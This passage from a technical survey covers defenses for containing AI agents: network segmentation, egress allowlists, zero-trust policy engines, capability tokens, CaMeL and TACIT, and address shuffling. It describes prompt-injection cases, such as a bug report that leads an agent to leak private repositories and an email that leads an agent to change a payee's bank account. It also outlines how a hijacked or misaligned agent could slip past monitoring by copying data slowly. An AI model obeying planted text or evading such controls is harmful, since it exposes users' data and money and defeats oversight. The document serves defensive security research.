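The agent cannot reach the other 156 hosts. Segmentation has cut its potential reach by 78%, a large improvement but less than the 98% found by counting only the hosts it can reach directly.

The figure of 43 allows for only one stepping stone, so it is not the worst case. If the agent also exploited a test machine with access to 60 more hosts, the total would be 103. A company can find the upper limit by assuming that the agent can exploit every system it reaches, and a computer can calculate this almost instantly for a network of 200 hosts. Finding out which systems the agent can actually exploit is much harder. AI systems can turn newly published flaws into working attacks within minutes, so it seems unwise to assume that a server is safe because nobody has attacked it yet.

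The agent might not need to exploit a flaw. Automated testing runs the code that developers submit, and here the agent is one of the developers. It could submit a test that scans the network from the test machine, and the repository server would still be working as its owners intended.

The calculation also shows where new restrictions would help most. Blocking the agent from the issue tracker would reduce its potential reach only from 43 to 42, and the agent could no longer see the bug reports. Limiting the repository server's connections to five test machines would reduce the agent's reach to 8. Companies that write careful rules for an agent's own connections may neglect the connections of the services it uses, which account for most of the exposure in this example.

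### Egress allowlists

An egress allowlist names the outside destinations that a system may contact and blocks everything else. In the graph, it replaces an edge to the whole internet with edges to a few sites. An agent that has copied customer data can't send it to an arbitrary server, and one that has read planted instructions can't fetch more of them from the attacker's website.

The allowlist has to apply to the services the agent uses as well as to the agent itself. Otherwise the package server could still give the coding agent a way online, as one did for OpenAI's supposedly isolated models. A permitted site can also be a risk if anyone can upload to it. For example, allowing a public code-hosting site lets the agent exchange data with every user of that site, including an attacker with a free account.

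The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval for actions where mistakes could have serious consequences, including network egress. Approving every connection would be impractical for an agent that downloads hundreds of packages a day. NIST warns of consent fatigue, where people get so many requests that they click "allow" without reading them. It would make more sense for a person to approve additions to the allowlist and let the firewall handle individual connections.

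### Broad permissions and hidden intent

Zero trust enforces whatever policy the organisation has written, even if that policy allows far more than the task requires. The usual remedy is to narrow the scope of access. NIST mentions Rich Authorization Requests, an addition to OAuth that lets a program ask for a specific action, such as reading one supplier's invoices, instead of general access to the billing system. The six agencies advise giving credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them, and revoking the extra rights as soon as the task ends. Capability-based access goes further by tying each right to a reference the agent holds.

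Narrow scopes suit predictable work, such as copying invoices from one system to another, which requires the same two permissions every day. A debugging agent, however, may need a log file that nobody expected it to open. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply least privilege to agents whose actions are hard to predict, but do not offer an answer. The company can grant extra access in advance or make the agent stop and ask, which brings back consent fatigue. A person could instead approve a plan for the whole task, an approach that NIST says AI providers are developing. This would reduce interruptions, but the person would have to understand the plan well enough to spot an unnecessary step.

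A decision point also cannot determine why an agent makes a request. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey its intent, but the agent's own statement would be weak evidence, since a hijacked or misaligned agent could give a false reason. The agencies suggest comparing what an agent says it will do with what it does, which could catch a careless agent or one whose behaviour changes suddenly.

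It is less likely to catch an agent that works slowly. In the human resources example, an agent that copied 30 records a day would stay within the normal range and could copy the files of 1,000 employees in 34 days. An agent's normal behaviour also varies more than an employee's. A request at three in the morning is suspicious from an accountant but ordinary from an agent that works around the clock. Booth and colleagues also warn that an agent may combine pieces of information that are harmless separately but sensitive together. A policy engine that judges each request alone would approve the request for each piece.

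Zero trust can't prevent the misuse of access that an agent properly holds, but a company can limit the damage by dividing the work, for example by letting one agent read data and another make changes. For high-stakes actions, the agencies recommend agreement among several agents as well as human approval. Copies of the same model aren't fully independent checks, because text that deceives one may deceive the others. Human reviewers are more independent, but they can also miss a hidden flaw in a long code change.

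### Rules that go out of date

Segmentation rules become less accurate as the network changes. Staff add a connection for a project and forget to remove it, or give a new server an old server's address, and the new server inherits the old one's permissions. CISA acknowledges that fine-grained segments are hard to develop and maintain. Larger segments are easier to manage but allow more lateral movement, so they need more monitoring. A company that writes very precise rules but cannot keep them up to date may be less secure than one with a simpler design.

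Companies can respond by testing continuously. CISA recommends defining and testing the rules as part of deploying new software, and reviewing the whole approach periodically. A company could also recalculate each agent's transitive reach every night and have someone investigate any increase. In the example, this check would detect the jump from 43 to 103 caused by a test machine's new connections, even though the agent's own rules had not changed.

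A calculation like this misses any server that is not in the inventory, and it treats a firewall as working correctly even if a fault lets traffic through. Trying real connections from the agent's machine can reveal such faults, and companies also hire red teams to look for routes that the rules were supposed to close. Neither method rules out other routes. The results also become outdated quickly if staff change the rules every day.

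### The policy engine as a target

Like the NHP server, the decision point is a single point of control, so an attacker who took it over could open connections that the rules forbid. Rose and colleagues warn that a human administrator could also disrupt operations by mistake. The stored policies are valuable even to an intruder who can only read them, because they show which accounts can access which data.

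The main protection is separate administration. The policy engine should run on the control plane, where ordinary systems cannot access it, and only dedicated administrator accounts should be able to open the policy store. Every change needs an auditable log entry. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs, which would make it harder for an agent to hide its changes.

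Checking every request and dividing the network works well against an agent whose job has nothing to do with security, but less well where companies use AI to manage these defenses. Rose and colleagues noted in 2020 that such software may face weaker authentication requirements than a human administrator, for example an API key where a person would need a second factor. An attacker who tricked the software might get it to grant unauthorized access. A company can reduce this risk by having the agent propose rule changes for a person to approve, though this slows the response to an attack.

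Separation does not remove every route either, because enforcement points have to communicate on both the control plane and the data plane. A flaw in one of them could give an agent a path to the policy administrator. Even without taking control of anything, an attacker can stop systems from connecting to each other by making the decision point unavailable. Rose and colleagues suggest running copies of the decision point in several locations. A company might also let enforcement points reuse recent decisions during an outage, but then an agent could keep access that the policy engine would have withdrawn.

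## Giving an agent only the specific rights its task needs

In a zero trust system, an agent can request any resource whose name it knows, and the policy engine decides whether to grant the request. With capability-based access, an agent can use only the references it holds, called capabilities, and cannot request anything else. The idea is about 60 years old, but tests on AI agents are recent.

### Access lists and capabilities

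Most computer systems control access by attaching a list to each resource, such as a file, that records who may use it and how. A capability instead belongs to the program that uses the resource. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word in 1966 in a design for an operating system that would run several programs at once.

The two approaches can describe the same permissions. For three agents at the company with the coding agent, they might look like this:

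| | Code repository | Issue tracker | Payroll database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | read, write | read | none |
| Support agent | none | read, write | none |
| Payroll agent | none | none | read, write |

Each column is an access list that the system stores with the resource, and each row is a list of capabilities that the system keeps for the agent.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that access lists and capabilities are not equivalent, although many researchers had regarded them as equivalent because both contain the same information. With an access list, the caller has to name the resource it wants, so callers and resources need a shared set of names, such as file names. The caller can use any name in that set, whether or not it has permission. A capability is both the name and the permission, so a caller can't have one without the other. Rajani,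 Garg and Rezk later proved formally, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, that the two kinds of system are fundamentally different.

Access lists also need names for the callers. Administrators can list employees, but not every program that starts and stops during the day, so they usually grant rights to accounts, which several programs may share. In a capability system, each running program has its own rights, so two copies of the same coding agent could have access to different files if one is fixing a billing bug and the other is correcting the documentation.

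### Why an agent cannot name what it was not given

Miller and colleagues use the term ambient authority for rights that a program exercises without selecting them. They compare it to a building where doors have no keys and open for the right people. File permissions on Unix work this way. A program asks for a file by name, and the operating system checks the account's permissions. An agent on an employee's laptop can therefore try one file name after another and open any file that the employee may read.

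A pure capability system has no ambient authority. One example is seL4, a small operating system kernel whose developers have proved mathematically that it enforces its access rules. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) ran teams of AI agents on it. A program on seL4 refers to a capability by its position in the program's own list, which the kernel keeps in memory that no program can alter. Suppose the coding agent has capabilities for the repository, the package server and the issue tracker in positions 1 to 3. If it tries position 4, the kernel refuses the call because that position is empty. Even if the agent tried every position, it would find only the three services it already had.

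An agent in a capability system has no equivalent of a port scan, so limiting what it can reach also limits what it can discover. A coding agent can't reach a forgotten test server nearby because nobody granted it a capability for that server, and nobody has to remember the server exists to keep the agent out. If the agent reads the payroll database's name in a configuration file, it still can't use the name to connect.

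An agent can gain capabilities later if another program passes them on. In the systems that Miller and colleagues describe, the sender needs a capability for the recipient as well as one for the resource, so passing on capabilities can't connect two groups of programs that had no path between them. A company can work out the most an agent could ever acquire by drawing the graph of capabilities, much as it would trace which machines can be reached, directly or through others, in a segmented network.

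### The confused deputy

The best-known argument for capabilities is a story in *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). Hardy calls it nearly true and says it took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Tymshare had a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file in which to write debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on how people used the programming language in a file called STAT in the same directory. To let the compiler write to STAT, Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX.

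That directory also contained BILL, the file with the company's billing information. A user who had learned the file's name entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open BILL because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could have refused to write to any file in SYSX, but some users might have had a legitimate right to write there. It could have refused to write only to BILL, but the directory contained other sensitive files, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one was added. Tymshare instead added a command that let a program choose whether to use its own permission or the user's. But some programs needed more than two sources of permission, and the command covered only file access.

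The compiler was a deputy acting partly for Tymshare and partly for the user, and it could not specify whose permission it was using. With capabilities, Tymshare would have given the compiler one for STAT, and the user would have supplied another for the debugging file. A user without permission to write to BILL could not have supplied a capability for it.

An agent that reads hostile text while holding its user's rights is in much the same position. Alhindi describes an attack on an agent connected to GitHub, where developers share code. The agent read a bug report in a public repository that contained an instruction to copy data from private repositories into a public page. The agent copied the data, which it could do because its access token worked for all the user's repositories. The token corresponds to the compiler's permission for SYSX, and the bug report to the file name that the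 user typed. If the agent had held a capability only for the public repository, it would have had no private data to copy, even if it had believed the bug report.

The comparison no longer holds when the agent needs both rights for its task. Miller and colleagues point out that removing ambient authority makes it possible for the deputy to avoid confusion but doesn't guarantee that it will, because it still has to use each right for its proper purpose. A compiler with separate capabilities for statistics and debugging output will do this every time if its code is correct. A language model reads its instructions and data as one stream of text, and planted text can cause it to use a right for the wrong purpose.

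### Narrowing and revoking a token

The seL4 kernel can protect capabilities inside one computer. Between computers, a program usually proves its rights by sending a token, a string of data that the receiving service checks. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token, called a macaroon, whose holder can narrow the rights it grants by adding restrictions, called caveats, without contacting the service that issued it.

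Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. Suppose that at 14:00 a coordinating program has full access to the company's repositories and wants a coding agent to read the billing repository for ten minutes. The repository server has a secret key $k$ and has issued the coordinator a token with a random identifier. Its signature is

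$$s_0 = \text{HMAC}(k, \text{identifier})$$

The coordinator adds three caveats and uses each signature as the key for the next:

$$s_1 = \text{HMAC}(s_0, \text{"repository = billing"})$$

$$s_2 = \text{HMAC}(s_1, \text{"operation = read"})$$

$$s_3 = \text{HMAC}(s_2, \text{"time < 14:10"})$$

The agent receives the identifier, the three caveats and $s_3$, but none of the earlier signatures. When it makes a request, the server starts from $k$, recalculates the chain and compares the result with $s_3$. It then checks that the request satisfies all three caveats.

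To delete the time limit, the agent would need the shorter token's signature, $s_2$, which it can't calculate from $s_3$. It can add a fourth caveat, for instance to limit a helper to reading one folder. Adding "time < 18:00" wouldn't extend access, because the server requires every caveat to hold and the original limit still ends access at 14:10.

Birgisson and colleagues suggest very short lifetimes as one way to revoke access. Creating a macaroon takes so little computation that each one can be valid for only seconds. A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service. For example, the coordinator could require a new approval from the security team's server every minute, and the agent would lose access soon after the server stopped issuing approvals. Expiry limits how long an agent has access but not how much data it can read in that time, and an agent could copy the whole billing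 repository well within ten minutes.

Capability systems inside one computer can revoke access through a forwarder, a small program between the agent and the resource. The agent gets a capability for the forwarder, which passes the agent's requests to the resource. When the owner tells the forwarder to stop, the agent loses access, and so does any program the agent gave the capability to.

### Keeping planted text out of the plan

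CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses the part of the confused deputy problem that narrow rights leave open. It uses two language models so that the one choosing the actions never reads untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, give the example of a user who wants an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short Python program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary.
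2. An interpreter runs the program. When it retrieves the notes, it labels them with their source and with who may read them.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the notes can't make it send anything.
4. The interpreter carries the labels over to the summary. Before it sends the message, it checks them against a policy, which might forbid sending private data to anyone without permission to read it.

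CaMeL calls these labels capabilities. They stay attached to data and restrict where it may go, whereas a capability in the older sense is a reference that a program uses to reach a resource.

Researchers usually test such designs on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 70 tools in simulated settings such as an office and a bank. The attacks are instructions placed in the data that the tools return. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all of these attacks at comparable task performance. Later tests confirmed the security but found a much larger loss in task performance. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. The SecureClaw system and Progent, which checks the details of each tool call against a policy, each completed 59 tasks,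 but four attacks succeeded against SecureClaw and 24 against Progent.

The results were even worse on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. *RATION* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 completed between 60% and 75% of tasks without a defense, and none with CaMeL. *AutoDojo* (2026) notes that CaMeL needs extensive policies for each set of tasks, so the setup may partly explain this result. But the design also requires the privileged model to write its program before it sees any data. A debugging agent often can't do that, because the error message in one file determines which file it should open next.

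More capable models lose less performance under CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured an average drop of 21.6 percentage points across five models on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, but only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The strongest models also needed CaMeL less in a separate test with planted instructions. Without it, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks and Fable 5 all but 1.5%, though these were standard attacks from a public benchmark. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a red-teaming competition with 272,000 attacks in which some succeeded against each of 13 leading models, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. At the lowest rate, an attacker who filed 200 different bug reports could expect one to work.

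CaMeL offers less protection against misalignment because it relies on the privileged model to write a program that does what the user asked. A misaligned model could write a harmful program without reading any planted text. The policies on tool calls would still apply, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that they can block some unsafe actions even when the plan is corrupt. But each policy checks one call at a time, so a harmful sequence of individually acceptable calls could get through.

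### Designs that treat the model as hostile

Other designs restrict the agent even if the model misbehaves. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, in which the agent acts by writing programs in a restricted form of Scala. The compiler tracks which capabilities each part of a program uses, and rejects the program before it runs if any part exceeds what the agent was given. Confidential files arrive in a sealed wrapper, and the agent can process their contents only with functions that have no side effects, such as writing to a file or contacting the network. A separate, trusted model can summarise a sealed document, but the summary stays sealed too.

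Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials with each of two models, using both planted instructions and users who asked for the secrets outright. No secret appeared in either agent's output. Without the wrapper, one of the models, MiniMax M2.5, revealed secrets in 8 of the 11 trials with a malicious user. The restrictions had little effect on performance. On a customer service benchmark, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 points higher than with ordinary tool calls, and on a set of real software bugs MiniMax M2.5 fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. Unlike CaMeL, TACIT lets the agent look at ordinary results before it writes its next program, which probably explains much of the difference. TACIT doesn't prevent timing leaks, in which an agent reveals a secret through how long a calculation takes.

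Alhindi's seL4 system isolates every agent and every tool in its own compartment, and an agent can call only the functions for which it has a capability. The test used 249 attack cases from the banking and Slack parts of AgentDojo, with gpt-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 48% when the agent had a capability for every function to 7% when it had capabilities only for the functions its task needed. The model still saw descriptions of all the functions, and the kernel refused 2,095 calls that the agent had no right to make.

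Without an attack, task completion fell from 68% to 58%. Alhindi considers this drop statistically insignificant, but with only 37 tasks the test could easily have missed a real loss of that size.

The most useful result on misaligned agents comes from a harsher version of the test, in which Alhindi replaced the model with a script that made every call the attack required, as a fully hostile agent might. With all the capabilities, the script succeeded in 248 of the 249 cases. With the restricted set, the kernel stopped 181 of those 248 attacks, or 73%. The other 67 needed only functions that the user's task also needed.

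Many of the attacks that succeeded in the main test used the function for sending money. An agent needs this function to pay a bill, and the capability for it placed no limit on the recipient. A macaroon could include a caveat that limits payments to the electricity company's account, if someone knows the account beforehand. If the agent has to read the account number from the bill, a forged bill can supply a different one. CaMeL can block payments to a recipient taken from an email, but it may then also block payment of the genuine bill.

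### Rights that combine across a team

Dividing a job among several agents gives each fewer rights, but they can still influence one another through the text they exchange. Under Meta's Rule of Two, an agent should be able to do no more than two of three things: read untrusted input, access private data, and change something or send data out. Alhindi built a team of five agents to pay suppliers, and every agent followed this rule. Only the email agent read suppliers' messages, and it could not see the firm's records or make payments.

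To check the team as a whole, Alhindi traced where text could travel. Let $T_U$ be the set of agents that untrusted text can reach, $T_P$ the set that private data can reach, and $A_C$ the set of agents that can change something or send data out. The team breaks the rule if some agent belongs to all three:

$$T_U \cap T_P \cap A_C \neq \varnothing$$

Four of the five agents did. The email agent passed text to the invoice agent, which passed it to the coordinator. The agents that approved and made payments received it through notes in a shared ledger.

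Alhindi then sent the team an email with a genuine invoice and a hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank account. In 40 runs, the instruction reached the coordinator 23 times, and the coordinator changed the account 7 times. The attacker received no money because the team had approved each invoice with the old account details, but the next payment would have gone to the attacker. Replacing the email agent with a simple program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier stopped the attack in all 40 runs.

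A coding agent can't work from four fixed fields because it needs to read the whole bug report. Here, Alhindi suggests denying the agents that the text can reach either private data or the power to act.

CaMeL has the same difficulty with teams of agents. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, one agent retrieved job applications from a database, and a coordinating agent pasted a summary into its instructions for a third agent. Each agent used CaMeL, but the third treated everything from the coordinator as a trusted request, so it followed a command hidden in the database and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues then developed multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data through separate channels. Across five models, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL.

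### Copied tokens and delegation

On seL4, an agent can't copy a capability into an email, because the kernel never reveals it as data. A macaroon is an ordinary string, so anyone with a copy can use it within its caveats. Miller and colleagues compare such tokens to keys that people can duplicate and give to anyone, and consider them weaker than capabilities that can be passed only along existing connections.

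A caveat can tie a macaroon to one network address, but programs on the same machine would share that address. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) proposes tokens that also record which agent delegated the right, how much of a quota remains, and a number valid for only one call. An agent then couldn't multiply its quota by distributing copies of its token. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes keeping private keys in a separate module so that they never appear in the text a model reads. A hijacked agent could still use a key that it can't copy, as with an NHP key in secure hardware.

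Most of these designs let agents narrow the rights they pass on but never widen them, so an agent can't create a helper more powerful than itself. Agents with different rights can still cooperate, however. If one can read customer records and another can send email, the first can pass records to the second without transferring any rights.

### Ambient authority underneath

Few companies run their agents on seL4. Alhindi had to write the tools as small C programs, and most existing agent software can't run in the compartments without changes. The prototype also ran on an emulated computer in a configuration that the kernel's proofs don't cover, and the program connecting the agents to their language model ran outside seL4.

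A capability system on top of Windows or Linux works only if the agent never gets direct access to the operating system. In TACIT, the compiler's guarantees end when an agent starts an external command, because that command runs with whatever rights the operating system gives it. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only a few specific commands and adding a sandbox. This seriously restricts coding agents, which run external programs constantly.

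The network raises a similar problem. An agent with a capability for "the network" can again try any address, including the forgotten test server's. TACIT avoids this by granting access only to named hosts, but the company would still need firewalls and segmentation for any program that bypasses TACIT. Hardy warned that some systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms ended up with the disadvantages of both.

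### Predicting what a task needs

Alhindi took each task's list of functions from the benchmark's solutions. This is a best case, as Alhindi acknowledges, because nobody has a solution to consult before an agent starts real work. An administrator wary of leaving out a needed function would probably grant more of them, and more attacks would succeed.

Many requests don't contain enough information to set the rights precisely. *AutoDojo* sorts the 60 tasks in AgentDyn by how much the user leaves open. The user specifies everything in only 18 of them. In 30, the user leaves open some detail of an action, such as the recipient of a message, and in 12, which action to take. *CAPMAS* (2026) uses cryptographic tokens called macaroons to pass rights between agents, but it needs a separate step to work out which rights a request calls for, because the tokens only enforce limits that have already been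 set.

*Agent libOS* (2026) sets an upper limit for the whole task and checks each operation against both that limit and the agent's own capabilities. The limit could be fairly generous as long as the agent receives individual rights only when it needs them. If the coding agent needed an unexpected log file, it could request a token to read only that file for ten minutes. Someone would still have to judge the request, but mistakenly approving it would expose only that file, while a general login could expose the whole server.

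## Changing addresses and replacing hosts on a schedule

Moving target defense keeps changing addresses, software or hosts, so an address that an agent found yesterday may no longer work today. This works mainly against scanning. An agent that looks up a system by name often gets the new address, and replacing a host does not cancel a stolen password.

### Origins

The idea became a research field through NITRD, the programme that coordinates US federal research on computing. NITRD received 238 responses to its requests for new approaches to security, sorted the ideas into five categories, including moving target defense, and discussed them at a summit in August 2009. NITRD's *National Cyber Leap Year Program Development Framework* gave moving target defense the slogan "Attacks only work once if at all". It argued that computer systems change so little that an attacker can study one at leisure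 and reuse the same exploits for a long time. If systems kept changing, every attack would need new reconnaissance.

NITRD's *Cybersecurity Game-Change Research & Development Recommendations* (2010) made moving targets one of three research themes. The changes were meant to look unpredictable to attackers but remain manageable for defenders. NITRD acknowledged that the approach went against the usual advice that complexity adds risk, and warned that the changes could disrupt older systems. The theme also appeared in the federal research strategy, which the government released in December 2011 (NITRD, 2014).

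Address space layout randomization (ASLR), which works inside a single computer, is one of the few moving target defenses in wide use. Many attacks make a program jump to a chosen position in memory, so the attacker has to know what is stored where. ASLR places a program's code and data at random positions when the program starts. Windows, Linux, Android and Apple's systems all use it.

*Dependency Graph Analysis and Moving Target Defense Selection*, a 2016 paper from Sandia National Laboratories, suggests that most other methods failed to catch on because they often break things that users and administrators depend on. ASLR mostly avoids this because people who use a program never need to know its memory positions. The paper estimates that ASLR increases the burden on attackers by roughly a quarter and on users by less than 1%, although these figures come from a scoring model, not measurements.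 Network addresses are harder to change because legitimate programs need them too.

### What changes, how and when

*Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) organises moving target defense by what to move, how to move it and when. A defender can move IP addresses, port numbers, operating systems, virtual machines or software. Fronczyk and Rawski also change the paths that data takes through the network.

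There are three ways to make a change:

- Shuffling rearranges or randomizes existing settings, for example by giving a database a new address every minute.
- Diversity uses different implementations of the same function. If a company alternates between two web server programs, an exploit for one may fail on the other.
- Redundancy runs several copies of a component so that the service survives the loss of one. Without diversity, it can also help an intruder, because all the copies have the same flaws.

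A time-based defense makes changes at fixed or random intervals. Long intervals give an intruder time to find and attack a target, while short ones use resources and disturb users even when nobody is attacking. An event-based defense makes changes only after an alert, so it depends on detecting the intruder. Hybrid designs respond to alerts but also set a maximum time between changes, in case an intruder goes unnoticed.

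### How address shuffling works

Early address-shuffling schemes changed the host's real address. One of them, NASR, used the service that assigns addresses on a local network. Each change broke open connections, and changes could happen at most once every 15 minutes. Later designs keep the real address fixed and give other machines a temporary virtual address for the host.

This is easiest on a software-defined network, where a central program called the controller tells the switches how to forward traffic. *OpenFlow Random Host Mutation* introduced such a design in 2012. Sharma, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *FRVM*, developed the approach further. If the coding agent wanted to read a bug report on such a network, the exchange would run roughly as follows:

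1. The controller assigns the issue tracker an unused virtual address for one rotation period. The tracker's own settings still contain its real address.
2. The agent's machine looks up the tracker's name in DNS. The controller intercepts the reply and replaces the real address with the current virtual one.
3. The agent's machine sends a packet to the virtual address. The first switch has no rule for this packet and asks the controller, which installs rules in the switches along the route.
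4. The first switch replaces the agent's own real address with a virtual one, so the tracker does not learn it.
5. The last switch before the tracker translates the virtual destination back to the real address and delivers the packet. Replies undergo the same translation in reverse.
6. When the rotation period ends, the controller assigns the tracker a new virtual address, and new connections have to use it.

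Administrators sometimes need a fixed address, for example when DNS is down, so the controller lets authorized users connect to a real address. It checks their permission for each connection and translates the address as usual.

### Random host mutation on an ordinary network

Most companies do not have a software-defined network. *Random Host Mutation for Moving Target Defense* (Al-Shaer, Duan and Jafarian) adapts the method to ordinary routers by placing a gateway at the edge of each subnet (a group of hosts connected through one switch). The gateways translate addresses, edit DNS replies, and set the lifetime of each reply to match the rotation period so that clients do not store an address for too long.

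Routers have to know which subnet an address belongs to, and routing updates take time to spread. Random host mutation therefore changes addresses at two rates. At longer intervals, a controller gives each host a new range of unused addresses, and the gateways announce the new routes. The controller waits before reassigning a range to any host, and waits longer if the new host is similar to the previous one, because a scanner might apply what it learned about one to the other. Each host can then change addresses quickly within its range, since this requires no new routes.

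The gateways choose these quick changes without consulting one another. They share a secret key $K$ and a counter $j$ that increases with each rotation period. If the host's range contains the addresses $a_1$ to $a_p$, its address in period $j$ is

$$A_j = a_{(H(K,j) \bmod p)+1}$$

where $H$ is a hash function. Suppose the range has 64 addresses and the hash gives 1,000. Dividing 1,000 by 64 leaves a remainder of 40, so the host uses address number 41. Every gateway gets the same result, but an outsider without the key cannot predict it.

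Open connections keep their old virtual addresses. The gateway stores each old address until the connection closes or has been idle for a long time, and the controller does not give that address to another host until then. One host may therefore have several virtual addresses at once. Al-Shaer and colleagues tried this on a campus network with three subnets, each with up to three hosts whose addresses changed. File downloads, video streams and web browsing continued through many address changes, but they note that the trial was too small to show how well the method scales.

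Keeping connections open also helps an intruder. If the coding agent connects to a database it should not use, the connection lasts through every later address change until one side closes it or someone revokes it.

### One address per service

FRVM, short for Flexible Random Virtual IP Multiplexing, gives each service on a host its own virtual address. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, three hosts run six services:

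| Host | Port | Virtual address |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 10.0.0.100 |
| 1 | 80 | 192.168.0.31 |
| 1 | 25 | 10.0.0.103 |
| 2 | 21 | 192.168.0.31 |
| 2 | 25 | 10.0.0.100 |
| 3 | 80 | 10.0.0.103 |

One host runs three services, another runs two and the third runs one, but a scanner would find three addresses with two open ports each and might conclude that each address was a machine running two services. Taking over the service on port 23 of 10.0.0.100 would not put an intruder on the machine that runs the mail service on port 25 of that address. A later design, *Random Host and Service Multiplexing for Moving Target Defense in Software-Defined Networks* (2019), also randomizes the port numbers.

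An ordinary DNS lookup requests a host's address without naming a port, and Sharma and colleagues do not explain how FRVM's controller knows which service the client wants. A company could solve this by giving every service its own name. The researchers also promise no disruption for users but give no procedure for connections that are open when the addresses change. Their evaluation consists of probability calculations for scanning attacks.

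### Finding a moving host by name

Al-Shaer and colleagues expected scanners to avoid DNS because they might not have the hosts' names and because lookups would make the scanners easier to detect. Neither reason applies to the coding agent, which has the names in its configuration files and looks them up as part of its ordinary work.

In *Characterizing Network-Based Moving Target Defenses*, Green, MacFarland and colleagues write that every such defense has a mapping service that tells clients where a target currently is. Moving the target forces clients to use this service, which then has to distinguish trustworthy clients from untrustworthy ones. A DNS-based design can separate clients that look up an address from those that scan for one, but it can't tell a legitimate client from an automated attacker that requests an address and uses it immediately.

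Suppose the payroll database gets a new virtual address every minute. The old IP address in the coding agent's configuration file stops working, but the database's name next to it still works. The random host mutation and FRVM papers describe exchanges in which the controller checks authorization when a caller uses a real address, but not when the caller looks up a name. The agent would receive the database's current address and could try the payroll password from the same file.

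The lookup service would prevent this if it checked the caller's identity before answering, as StealthDNS does in NHP. The identity check would then provide most of the protection against this agent, but moving the database would still help if an address leaked another way, such as through a log.

Green and colleagues describe a design called MT6D, which needs no lookup because the client and the target share a key from which both calculate the target's next address. In one experiment, the addresses changed every 10 seconds. An agent can't follow these changes without the key, but it may not notice them if it runs on a machine that has the key.

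Shuffling also protects only enrolled hosts, so the forgotten test server would stay at its old address. Under random host mutation, even an enrolled host may be exposed to its neighbours, because traffic within its subnet normally bypasses the gateway, as it would a network firewall. On a software-defined network, the switches could translate the addresses in this traffic.

### Destroying and restarting workloads

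A defender can also replace the host or program itself. *ADA* (Sheriff, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an Adaptive Defense Agent for AI services that run on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing programs in containers. Its central component is a controller that can simply follow a timetable.

Kubernetes runs each copy of a service in a pod, which starts from an image, a stored copy of the program and its files. An administrator sets a rotation period for the service. When a pod reaches that age, ADA has Kubernetes replace it with a new one from the original image. If the service keeps no data of its own between requests, users should hardly notice.

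The restart clears the pod's memory and temporary files, which removes any malicious program that was running only there. The new pod usually has a new IP address. An intruder who gets in just after a restart can stay for almost the whole rotation period, but must break in again to stay longer. By default, ADA leaves storage volumes and configuration unchanged, so anything the intruder saved there remains.

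Sheriff and colleagues say that a restart also nullifies compromised credentials in the pod, but this is true only of credentials that expire with the pod. An intruder who has copied a database password can use it from another machine until someone changes it, and the new pod will normally need the same password. The paper recommends using short-lived credentials and changing secrets on the same schedule as the pods, which would address this if every service that accepts the credentials supports it.

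The new pod also has the same flaws as the old one, because both come from the same image. An intruder with an automated exploit can run it again. Sheriff and colleagues warn that very frequent restarts could hide such an attack, because each restart removes the intruder before anyone notices, and the intruder soon infects the next pod. Restarts can also destroy evidence investigators would need.

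If the workload is an AI agent, a restart loads the same model with the same instructions, so it does nothing about misalignment that comes from the model. A coding agent hijacked by instructions planted in a bug report would lose them from its working memory, but the report would still be in the issue tracker, and the new copy might read it within minutes. Sheriff and colleagues list changing the runtime environment for each session as a defense against planted instructions, but this makes little difference if the model reads the same text.

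ADA remains a proposal with no reported experiments. Sheriff and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly a restart evicts an intruder, how much extra work it causes the attacker, and how much delay and computing it adds. They acknowledge that restarts may not stop an attacker who steals data immediately, and that services with long-running tasks or stored data would need a way to save their state. An agent halfway through a long debugging task would need this too.

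### Predicting a scanner's next address

Fixed schedules move hosts even when nobody is looking for them. In *LLM*, Li (2026) proposes a schedule that responds to scanning. The title stands for "LSTM Look-ahead Moving Target Defense", not "large language model". An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a fairly small neural network that learns patterns in sequences.

The design is for a small subnet with 256 addresses, most of them unused. When a packet arrives for an unused address, the controller records it as a suspicious probe. Three LSTMs predict the next probes from the recent ones. Li trained one on sequential scanning, one on scanning that concentrates near hosts already found, and one on random scanning. The three models' combined votes produce a set of risky addresses.

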